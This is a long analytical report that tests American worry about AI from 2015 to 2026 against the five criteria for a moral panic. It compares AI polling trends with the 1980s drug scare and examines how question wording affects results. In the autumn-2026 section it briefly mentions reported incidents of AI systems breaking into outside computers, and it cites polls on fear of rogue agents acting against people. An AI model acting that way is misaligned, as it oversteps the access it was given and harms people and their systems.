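# Worry about AI risk tested against the criteria for a moral panic, 2015 to 2026

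## What a moral panic is and how its criteria are measured

A moral panic is a period in which a society reacts to a supposed threat to its values with more alarm than the threat warrants. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the concept in a 1972 book on the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five criteria for recognising one: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportionality and volatility. Researchers have since applied the concept to reactions to drugs, street crime, AIDS, child abuse, immigration and violence in the media.

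In 2023, the year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, some commentators began to describe worry about artificial intelligence (AI) as a moral panic. The worry covered many AI risks (harms that people fear from AI), including job loss, misuse and loss of human control. It also covered extinction risk, the possibility that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity. If the commentators were right, the worry should behave roughly as earlier panics did, rising suddenly around a villain, going beyond the evidence and then fading. Worry that lasted for years and spread across most of the population would fit the concept badly.

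### Cohen's concept

Cohen began with skirmishes between Mods and Rockers at English seaside towns in the early 1960s. He was less interested in the fighting than in the response, which looked like a massive overreaction. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), a review of the field, sets out the sequence Cohen drew from the case. A condition or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians defend those values, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities adopt some way of coping. The condition then disappears, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen distrusted rigid sequences and allowed that a panic could stop or change course.

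Cohen used "folk devil" for the person, group or thing that people blame for the threat. Newspapers made folk devils of the Mods and Rockers by exaggerating what they had done and predicting worse to come, until the names alone signified danger. A moral entrepreneur is a person or organisation that campaigns to have something recognised as a threat, whether or not the campaigner is right. Cohen also described the roles of the police, courts and politicians, who grow alert to signs of wider disorder and call for harsher measures, and of the public, in whose name everyone else acts. In the case of the Mods and Rockers, Parliament strengthened a drugs law that was already under way and passed a law on criminal damage in direct response.

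The word "panic" is a metaphor here. People in a moral panic preach, argue, legislate and change what the police treat as urgent. They do not flee or stampede, as Ben-Yehuda remarks in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Moral panics* (Fillieule, 2013). Researchers therefore look for moral panics in newspapers, opinion polls and statute books. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, puts the fear that a cherished way of life is in jeopardy at the centre of Cohen's account, and complains that the five criteria leave out this moral side.

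### The five criteria

Cohen described moral panic as a process. Goode and Ben-Yehuda listed the attributes a moral panic should have, so their version is easier to test against data.

Concern is a measurable rise in worry about a group, practice or thing. Goode and Ben-Yehuda proposed measuring it through opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying. A steady level of worry does not meet this criterion, however high it is.

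Hostility is growing anger at those held responsible, whom people come to treat as enemies of respectable society. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. An earthquake frightens people, but nobody caused it. Goode similarly distinguishes drug scares, which also involve a dealer or user to condemn, from stories about salmonella or bird flu, which frighten people through the physical danger alone.

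Consensus is wide agreement, in a society or a large part of it, that the threat is real and serious. Goode and Ben-Yehuda required only "a certain minimal measure of consensus" and accepted that organised opponents might dispute the threat. In the second edition of their book *Moral Panics* (2009), they add that most panics break out in particular sectors of society and leave other people bewildered. One of their cases, a hunt for homosexual men in Boise, Idaho, hardly reached beyond that city. Their original wording also required agreement that the folk devils caused the threat, so consensus and hostility overlap.

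Volatility means that worry erupts suddenly and usually declines quickly. Critcher calls panics fleeting, though the cases in the literature vary in length. The first British panic over mugging lasted thirteen months. The Boise scandal ran from November 1955 to January 1957. Goode and Ben-Yehuda date the panic over horror comics, which critics blamed for juvenile delinquency, from 1948 to 1956. The laws that a panic produces can last much longer than the fear, so a surviving law or agency is poor evidence that the worry behind it has survived. For example, the United States Congress passed the Mann Act in 1910 during a scare about the kidnapping of white women into prostitution, and the act is still in force.

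Disproportionality is worry greater than a sober estimate of the danger would support. Goode and Ben-Yehuda treated it as the foundation of the concept. Researchers can measure the other four criteria from records of opinion and behaviour. They can count the people who say they are worried to measure concern, compare one party with another to measure consensus, collect threats and punitive bills to measure hostility, and follow the numbers over time to measure volatility. To judge whether the worry is excessive, they also need an estimate of the danger from a source other than polls and the press.

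Such an estimate is sometimes easy to get. During the scare that led to the Mann Act, according to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody documented a single case of kidnapping and forced prostitution. More often the threat is real and people disagree about its size, and some sociologists doubt that anyone can say what level of alarm would be realistic. Goode responds by comparing harms. Alcohol damages the unborn children of women who drink heavily, yet in the 1960s it drew far less outrage than LSD. He also lists signs of disproportion, such as atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "plague" and "epidemic". These signs help identify exaggeration by campaigners and journalists, but they are little help in judging how large the danger is. For a harm that lies mostly in the future, such as extinction, there is also no record of past damage to consult.

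### The claim about AI

Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro made an early and explicit version of the claim in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023 by a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation. They argued that fear of a new technology follows a predictable "Tech Panic Cycle". At first, few people know the tool and fear is low. Campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians then spread alarm until it reaches a "height of hysteria". The fear subsides as the public takes up the tool and discovers that many of the predicted harms have not arrived. Finally, the critics move on to another technology. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request, in the rising stage, short of the peak. Their signs of panic included lurid headlines, Italy's ban on ChatGPT in March 2023,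 and an open letter with more than 25,000 signatures that called for a pause in AI development. They advised legislators to delay rules aimed at generative AI until the fear had passed.

In the cycle, worry fades as a technology becomes familiar, so worry about AI should fall as more people use it. This can be tested, but Grady and Castro set no date for the decline, and their own historical examples took decades. In film, a Danish justice minister was warning police chiefs about corrupting pictures in 1907. Herbert Samuel, as British Home Secretary, blamed the cinema for juvenile crime in 1916 and told Parliament in 1932 that it prevented more crime than it caused. In recorded music, the composer John Philip Sousa published his complaint against the phonograph in 1906, and the American musicians' union was still banning recordings in 1942. On that timescale, worry about AI that persisted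 to the end of 2026 would not refute the cycle, although it would count against volatility as Goode and Ben-Yehuda meant it.

Grady and Castro described a "tech panic" without using the five criteria. Their stages include rising concern, exaggeration and eventual decline, but do not require a folk devil. They accepted that some worries about AI were legitimate, including those about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings of people) and disputes over intellectual property.

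At the start of 2024, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a narrower and angrier claim, about extinction risk, in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, an essay that the technology blog Techdirt filed under "moral panic". The essay treats one newspaper story as a turning point, Kevin Roose's February 2023 account in the New York Times of a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After that, Weiss-Blatt writes, editors competed for the most frightening headline, and in June Time magazine ran a cover with the words "The End of Humanity". Two open letters gave the press more material. One, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause, and the other, from the Center for AI Safety, put AI in the same class of risk as pandemics and nuclear war.

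Much of the essay is about funding. Weiss-Blatt calculated that organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on work against existential risk from AI. In Cohen's terms, Weiss-Blatt was accusing these organisations of being well-funded moral entrepreneurs. Weiss-Blatt wrote that their campaign "may backfire" in 2024.

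Both arguments rely on headlines, open letters and campaigners' statements, with little about what ordinary people thought. These sources are evidence of how loudly some people were raising the alarm, but not of whether the public shared that alarm, how many groups within the public did, or how long it lasted. Goode and Ben-Yehuda had those questions in mind when they measured a panic themselves.

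### The American drug scare

*The American Drug Panic of the 1980s*, a chapter in the book that introduced the five criteria (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 1994), tracks the alarm over illegal drugs, especially crack cocaine, in the United States between 1986 and 1989. Its main measure is the most-important-problem question, which asks survey respondents to name the country's biggest problem without giving them a list. In April 1986, 2% of respondents to a New York Times/CBS News poll named drugs. By August the share was 13%. Two well-known young athletes, Len Bias and Don Rogers, had died of cocaine overdoses eight days apart in June, and congressional elections were due in November. The share peaked at 64% in September 1989, around the time President George Bush gave a televised address on drugs. Eleven months later it was 10%, which was 84% below the peak. Reason magazine's *Reality Check* reported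 the same drop at the time.

Gallup asked a similar question in a separate series of polls, and the two sets of figures should not be combined into a single series. Gallup's 1985 and 1986 figures come from Goode and Ben-Yehuda. The September 1989 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *63% Call Drugs Nation's Biggest Problem*, which reported a Gallup survey of 1,238 adults. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics later published one Gallup figure for each year from 1989 to 2004.

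| Date | New York Times/CBS News | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| January, May, October 1985 | – | 2%, 6%, 3% |
| April 1986 | 2% | – |
| July 1986 | – | 8% |
| August 1986 | 13% | – |
| May 1989 | – | 27% |
| September 1989 | 64% | 63% |
| November 1989 | 38% | – |
| April 1990 | 30% | – |
| July 1990 | 18% | 18% |
| August 1990 | 10% | – |
| March 1991 | – | 11% |
| March 1992 | – | 8% |

The two polls found nearly the same peak, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of wording or sampling. Their identical figures for July 1990 are a little suspicious. Goode and Ben-Yehuda attribute 18% to the New York Times/CBS News poll, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics reports 18% for Gallup in the same month. Goode and Ben-Yehuda may have taken their figure from the Gallup series, but the fall from 64% to 10% does not depend on that figure.

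The annual Gallup list has no reading near September 1989, so it misses that month's spike. Its readings of 27% in May 1989, 18% in July 1990 and 11% in March 1991 look like a gradual decline. Polls about AI that run once a year could miss a short spike in the same way.

News coverage also rose and fell, but magazine coverage peaked in 1986, three years before public concern did. Goode and Ben-Yehuda counted articles on a fixed set of drug topics in the *Reader's Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of magazines. They found 103 in 1985, 280 in 1986, 116 in 1987, 133 in 1988, 222 in 1989 and 128 in 1990. Coverage and concern moved together more closely in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times, drug coverage in major newspapers, news magazines and wire services quadrupled between June and September, while the share of people naming drugs in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in May to 63%.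 Public attention was shallow, though, with only 49% of respondents saying they were following drug stories very closely and 24% able to identify William Bennett, the official in charge of national drug policy.

The most-important-problem question asks each person to name a top problem, so the share naming one issue can fall because more people name another. Between May and September 1989, the share naming the economy fell from 34% to 16% as more people named drugs. A year later, fewer people named drugs as more named the recession or the crisis in the Persian Gulf. A fall on this question shows that fewer people put an issue first, but they may still worry about it.

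A prompted question, which names the issue and asks how the respondent feels about it, can give a very different picture. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 83% of American high school seniors said in 1990 that they worried about drug abuse often or sometimes. That year, the share of adults naming drugs as the country's biggest problem dropped to 10%. Even in 1978, a quiet period for the issue, 66% of seniors said they worried about it. The comparison is loose because it sets teenagers against adults, but it still suggests that large majorities will say they worry about many things if a pollster mentions them. Answers to a prompted question about AI are therefore not comparable with the 64% of adults who named drugs as the biggest problem in 1989.

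There is plenty of evidence of hostility. In June 1986 Ed Koch, the mayor of New York City, urged the death penalty for dealers caught with a kilogram of cocaine or heroin. Mario Cuomo, the state's governor, who was reputed to be more temperate, proposed life imprisonment for selling three vials of crack, which cost about $50. Nancy Reagan, then First Lady and perhaps the leading moral entrepreneur of the episode, called every casual user an "accomplice to murder". Some officials remained hostile after most Americans had moved on to other problems. Reason reported that Daryl Gates, the Los Angeles police chief, told a Senate committee a year after public concern peaked that casual users "ought to be taken out and shot".

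Consensus was broad among politicians. The House of Representatives passed a drug bill in September 1986 by 393 votes to 16, and Jesse Jackson, a Democrat, spoke out against drugs alongside Nancy Reagan. Goode and Ben-Yehuda do not break down opinion by party or age, so the evidence for consensus among the public is mainly the size of the 64% figure. Political concern later fell. By 1993, according to a report they cite, the Clinton administration had moved the war on drugs from the top three national priorities to the last of 29.

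Disproportionality was the hardest criterion to judge. Some evidence pointed firmly towards a panic. Casual drug use fell throughout the 1980s, and in 1979, when use was near its height, drugs did not appear among the leading problems in Gallup's polls. Public worry plainly did not track the number of users. Some claims also went far beyond the evidence. Bennett put the number of "crack babies", infants supposedly damaged by their mothers' cocaine use, at 375,000, or one birth in ten. Later studies that allowed for drinking, smoking and poor medical care found that cocaine itself was probably not responsible for the damage.

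But heavy use of cocaine was rising, and so was the harm from it. Federal researchers found that in the hospitals they studied, non-lethal cocaine overdoses rose fivefold between 1979 and 1985, and lethal ones sixfold. Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered this increase real and serious, but argued that it could not have caused the alarm, since the campaigners hardly ever cited the figures and seemed not to know them. They answered "a qualified yes" to whether the episode was a moral panic, because drugs ranked first in the polls but possibly outside the top ten problems by actual harm, and because campaigners claimed more than the facts they had could support. Worry about AI could likewise be a moral panic even if the danger is growing, and exaggerated claims about AI would not prove that the danger is small.

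Volatile concern can take years to peak. In this case it first jumped in 1986, peaked more than three years later in 1989, and then collapsed in less than a year. An observer in 1988 would have seen lasting and perhaps still growing concern. Two or three years of steady worry about AI would therefore be weak evidence against a panic, and each further year without a collapse would strengthen that evidence.

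### Tests for each criterion

Goode and Ben-Yehuda attached no numerical thresholds to their criteria, even though they ask of the frightened public in the 2009 edition, "How scared do they have to be?" Any cut-off is therefore a judgement. Those in the table below are set well below the levels reached in the drug scare, which is used as the reference point, because it was one of the most intense episodes in the history of polling.

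The test for concern uses repeated polls, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. It requires a rise of ten percentage points because Gallup's 1989 survey had a margin of error of four points, and two surveys of that size can differ by nearly six points through sampling alone. It also requires a second sign of concern, so that the result doesn't depend on one oddly worded question.

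This report requires broader agreement for consensus than the authors do. They would accept agreement within one segment of society, but the dispute about AI is largely about whether the worry is broadly shared, and a test that a single political party could satisfy would not help settle it. Agreement about who is to blame counts under hostility.

The volatility test measures how much of the rise in worry later disappears, rather than how much of the total. Poll questions that name a problem can find widespread worry even in quiet years, as the 66% of teenagers who were worried in 1978 suggests, so the total may never fall by half even after a real panic has ended. The drug scare lost 87% of its rise in eleven months. The test allows two years for the fall because many polls about AI are annual. Disproportionality may be impossible to judge if serious estimates of the danger differ too much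 to serve as a standard.

| Criterion | Meets | Partly meets | Fails | US drug scare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Worry rises by ten points or more in a repeated poll, and news coverage or the share naming it the top problem at least doubles | Only one of these happens | Neither happens | Met: 2% to 64% in polls; 103 to 280 magazine articles |
| Hostility | Anger at an identifiable culprit grows, and leading politicians or much of the public treat the culprit as an enemy | Anger or distrust grows, but only small groups treat anyone as an enemy | People fear the thing and blame nobody | Met: calls to execute dealers and jail them for life |
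| Consensus | Majorities in most large groups, such as parties and generations, call the threat serious | Majorities in only some large groups do | No large group has such a majority | Met, on thin evidence: 64% in polls; House vote of 393 to 16 |
| Disproportionality | Public worry clearly exceeds a well-founded estimate of the danger | Prominent claims outrun the evidence, but it is unclear that public worry does | Worry matches the estimate or falls short of it | Met, with a qualification: first in polls, far lower by harm, but overdoses were rising |
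| Volatility | At least half of the rise disappears within two years of the peak | Between a quarter and a half disappears, or coverage collapses while worry holds | Less than a quarter disappears, or worry is still rising | Met: 87% of the rise gone in eleven months |

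## General worry about AI in repeated polls

General worry about AI in the United States jumped in 2023 and has not come back down. The clearest record is in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Since 2021, Pew has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the rise came between consecutive surveys in December 2022 and August 2023.

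### The jump in 2023

The dates and figures in the table come from the question sheet that Pew Research Center (2026) published with its latest survey.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
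| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, concern was almost the same as a year earlier. Within another eight months it had risen 14 percentage points. Pew changed its wording after the first survey, in 2021, which gave respondents a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". The surveys immediately before and after the rise used the same wording, so the change in wording cannot explain the rise.

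Sampling error cannot explain the 14-point jump either. A survey's result should fall within its margin of error of the true figure 95 times out of 100. Pew Research Center (2025) gave a margin of 1.6 percentage points for its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, and Pew gave 1.8 points for the June 2026 survey of 3,488. The margin for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For 2025 and 2026 this is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points, so the rise from 50% to 52% may be chance. The four readings since August 2023 are about what one would expect if the true share had been 51% throughout. But even two surveys with margins of five points each would rarely differ by more than seven points through sampling alone, which is half the size of the jump.

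The jump satisfies the polling half of the test for concern, but the series fails the test for volatility. That test required half of the 14-point rise to disappear within two years, which meant a fall to 45% by August 2025. Concern was 50% that June, down only two points, and it was back at 52% a year later.

Pew's yearly survey could have missed a short spike, as Gallup's yearly list did in the drug scare. If concern about AI peaked between the surveys of August 2023 and August 2024 and had lost half of its rise by June 2025, it must have reached at least 62% and then dropped by a dozen points. That is possible, but Pew has never recorded a figure above 52% in six surveys.

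The timing of the jump is weaker evidence of its cause, because ChatGPT spread during the same months that the news stories and open letters Weiss-Blatt blames for the alarm appeared. Polls taken before and after all of these cannot separate their effects. But hearing more about AI does not automatically raise overall concern. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023, while concern rose sharply. Over the next two years that share rose another 14 points, to 47%, and concern barely changed.

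A separate survey by Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey found a change of similar size over the same period. It reported that 38% of adults believed AI's benefits in everyday life outweighed its negatives, down from 48% in 2021 (Stevens, 2023).

### Opinion before ChatGPT

Pew's question does not go back to 2015. The best source for opinion that year is Monmouth University Poll (2023), which repeated a set of questions from April 2015 in telephone interviews with 805 American adults in late January 2023. General opinion had barely changed in nearly eight years. In 2015, 42% expected AI to do more harm than good to society, compared with 41% in 2023. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought they would hurt people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%. Meanwhile, the share who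 had heard a lot about recent developments in AI nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%.

The polling firm Cambridge Reports asked the question on harm and good in 1987, when 39% expected more harm than good, 20% expected more good, and 29% expected equal amounts of each. The share expecting more harm was also close to 40% in 2015 and at the start of 2023. Between 1987 and 2023, the share expecting more good fell to 9%, while the share expecting equal amounts rose to 46%. The Monmouth University Poll's 2015 release included the 1987 figures and a reassuring comment from Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, who said there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence.

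Monmouth gave a margin of error of 5.7 points for the 2023 survey, so a change in worry of six or seven points in either direction could have gone undetected. Monmouth also asked a hypothetical question, about what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". In January 2023, that wording may have brought to mind a robot with a mind of its own more readily than a chatbot. Opinion did change on some narrower questions. Opposition to armed drones that choose their own targets grew from 54% to 63%, and more people worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race.

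Even so, the result counts against the view that the press frightened a public with no previous opinion of AI, since about four in ten Americans were pessimistic long before ChatGPT was released. In late January 2023, when 60% of adults had heard of products such as ChatGPT, general pessimism in the Monmouth survey was no higher than in 2015. If Monmouth's question was sensitive enough to detect a change in mood, the jump came after that survey.

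### Did worry fade after 2023?

The best evidence that worry has faded comes from a question Gallup asks each year with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 5,835 adults, 31% chose more harm, down from 40% in 2023. That drop is well outside sampling error for a survey of that size. The share was still 31% a year later, in Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had meanwhile risen from 21% to 31%. Gallup's analysts connected the decline in concern with people's growing use of AI at work and in their personal lives, which is roughly what Grady and Castro's cycle would predict.

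In May 2025 it was reasonable to conclude from this series alone that the worry was fading. Between 2023 and 2025 the middle answer grew from 50% to 57%, while the share who saw more good than harm stayed at about 12%. The totals suggest that most people who stopped seeing AI as harmful moved to the middle answer rather than becoming enthusiasts.

The decline then reversed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share who saw more harm than good at 39%, one point below the 2023 figure. Trust in businesses fell to 27%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years reached 79%, the highest in four surveys.

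Gallup's series is hard to score on volatility because it began in 2023, so it can't show whether worry rose before then. If worry on Gallup's question had already risen by as much as it did on Pew's, the nine-point fall would have reversed nearly two thirds of that rise within a year. That would meet the test, even though the worry later returned. Monmouth's results give some reason to doubt such a rise. Its question offered the same three answers, and 42% chose more harm in 2015, slightly above Gallup's 40% in 2023. This would suggest that worry dipped below its usual level for two years and then returned to it. The comparison is rough because the two polls differed in wording and method.

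Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found worry increasing over the same year when it asked Americans whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, to 55% in March 2026. The increase does not seem to come from more people feeling that AI already affects them. In both surveys, 21% said AI affected their daily lives a lot, and the share who said it did not affect them at all rose from 14% to 17%.

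| Question and answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | 44% | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Gallup: fewer US jobs within 10 years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Pew: fewer US jobs within 20 years | – | 64% | – | 71% |

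Pew's steady results therefore miss some change in opinion. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share expecting harm rose by eight points in Gallup's surveys and eleven in Quinnipiac's, and more people came to expect job losses. Pew's results may differ because it asks how people feel about AI, while the other pollsters ask for a judgement about its effects. Someone who decides that AI does as much good as harm may still feel more concerned than excited, and would then change their answer in Gallup's survey but not in Pew's. Pew's question also can't detect growing worry among people who were already more concerned than excited.

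Polls since 2023 count against the idea that worry fades as a technology becomes familiar. Concern about AI stayed flat on one question and rose on the other, while more people used AI and felt they knew about it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023. The wording changed slightly in 2026, but use had already reached 34% the year before. In Gallup's surveys, the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

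People who know AI better tend to worry less. Gallup found this in 2024, although even among those who felt extremely knowledgeable, 31% saw more harm than good and 22% saw more good than harm. In a March 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of the whole public (YouGov, 2026). If using AI makes people less worried, something else has been making them more worried at about the same rate. Or the people who took up AI first may have been less worried to begin with, in which case using it changed little. Polls that report only totals don't show which explanation is right.

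### How wording changes the level

Whether a poll finds that most Americans worry about AI depends partly on the answers it offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five found more people negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap varied widely. The table below shows four of these surveys, plus a second Pew question and the March YouGov poll.

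| Survey | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, March 2026 | Effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
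| Ipsos, October 2026 | Bad or good for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

In the four surveys with a middle answer, between 27% and 52% of respondents chose it. Removing that option seems to increase positive answers much more than negative ones. Positive answers range from 9% to 16% in surveys with a middle option, and are 34% or 42% in those without one. Negative answers range from 39% to 52% with a middle option and from 55% to 57% without. The questions differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the answer options, but it suggests that many people who choose the middle answer are mildly optimistic. In Pew's June survey, worried people outnumber excited ones by more than five to one, and Roser notes that the ratio was about two to one in 2021. In the Quinnipiac and Ipsos surveys, negative answers outnumber positive ones by less than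 two to one.

The wording of the worried answer also affects the results. Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between two statements about AI. One described it as the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives. The other described it as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Each statement drew 49%. In the same month Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited and only 10% were more excited than concerned. People who are only uneasy about AI may not choose Gallup's second statement, because it makes two strong claims, that AI is very different from earlier technologies and that it threatens society. So Roser's title is slightly too strong, although it holds for the five surveys he compared.

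When Ipsos asked Americans how good or bad AI is for society, 57% gave a negative answer, but most of them did not choose the most extreme one. Overall, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

The tests of concern and volatility depend mainly on whether answers to the same question, asked in the same way, change over time. If a pollster offered a middle answer in 2023 and dropped it in 2026, reported worry could surge without anyone changing their mind. Comparing Gallup's 31% from 2025 with Ipsos's 57% from 2026 could also suggest a surge when opinion hadn't changed.

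Roser also left out every poll that used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and this excludes YouGov. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Excluding opt-in polls makes more sense for measuring levels than trends, since a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next will not create a rise or a fall.

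### The autumn of 2026

The strongest claim of a recent surge in worry comes from the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026, which followed widely reported incidents in which AI systems broke into outside computers. YouGov published the results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain, following a week of warnings about the technology.

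This is consistent with Pew's flat line, because Pew last surveyed people in June, before the autumn warnings. YouGov's American poll also differed from Pew's by asking how serious the risks of AI are. People can move from "somewhat" to "very" serious on a question like that while staying more concerned than excited on Pew's. Worry could therefore intensify and raise YouGov's figures without changing Pew's.

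It is less clear that worry about AI rose generally. In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

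The 64% made headlines, but earlier polls had already found large majorities saying that AI was moving too fast. In February, seven months earlier, Pew Research Center had found 63% saying that AI was advancing too quickly. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, the February share would have been 75%. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had found 71% saying that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The three pollsters asked in different ways, so the figures do not show a decline.

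The best check is a question that one pollster asked before and after the summer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. The two-point drop is too small to mean much, but the results show no sign of a September surge. One reason may be that the question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of AI systems escaping control while still expecting to get some use out of a chatbot at work.

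Worry was still high in October. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, which surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October and found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. This is the highest negative share in the table above, but it is not evidence of an increase since June because Ipsos offered no middle answer. It does suggest that general worry is unlikely to have collapsed straight after September. Later readings of YouGov's question will be needed to tell whether the rise YouGov reported was the start of a new climb or a brief reaction to the news.

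### What repeated polls leave out

Individuals can change their answers while the total stays the same. In Pew's surveys, 52% of people were more concerned than excited in August 2023, and 52% were in June 2026. These two groups could be almost entirely the same people, or they could have as little as 4% of the public in common. In 2023, concern rose by 14 points while the middle answer fell by ten and excitement by five. This suggests that people moved one step towards worry, but the same totals could also arise if some enthusiasts became worried and some worried people moved to the middle.

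Pew and Gallup both draw respondents from standing panels, so some people have probably answered these questions more than once. But the published trends compare totals, and only following each person's answers can show who changed their mind. This matters for the idea of a moral panic because a stable 52% could result from a series of short scares, each affecting different people. There is already some sign of offsetting changes in Pew's surveys, where concern has risen among younger adults since 2023 and fallen among older ones.

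These long-running American polls also show little about people's priorities. As with drugs in 1990, worry about AI could stay above 50% when pollsters ask about it by name, even if most people care more about prices, crime or their health.

A general question does not specify a harm, so respondents who are more concerned than excited may be thinking of their jobs, their children's schoolwork, their privacy or human extinction. Pew Research Center found that job loss was one of the main reasons for concern in 2021, and the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026. The general measure did not change by more than sampling error over those two years, so the public may have become more worried about work and less worried about something else.

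## Fear of losing control of AI, and AI's rank among public problems

Most Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, but hardly any mention AI when asked to name the country's biggest problem. In September 2026, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about this. In Gallup (2026), which covers January to July, no more than 1% in any month named computers or technology as the most important problem. Gallup's question measures which problem comes to mind first, whereas Quinnipiac's measures whether people agree that a particular threat is worrying.

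### Which dangers worry people

Loss of control means that AI systems act on their own in ways people do not want and cannot stop. It could do serious harm without killing everyone, and people could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI that works as they intend. Questions about control and questions about extinction therefore need to be read separately.

Americans worry more about misuse of AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose harm by autonomous AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The survey followed a run of warnings about rogue agents, which should have raised the share choosing agents. Many of the 52% probably worry about agents too, since respondents had to pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that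 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Fewer people worry about extinction than about more ordinary harms. YouGov's *AI* (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April about fifteen possible results of AI and, in a separate question, about the end of the human race. The table shows six of the fifteen, including the highest and the lowest.

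| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Stronger social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Declining human oversight is the concern closest to loss of control, and about as many people were worried about it as about deepfakes. But the phrase also covers a bank that lets software turn down loans, so the 80% who were worried about it are only weak evidence that people fear AI will escape human control.

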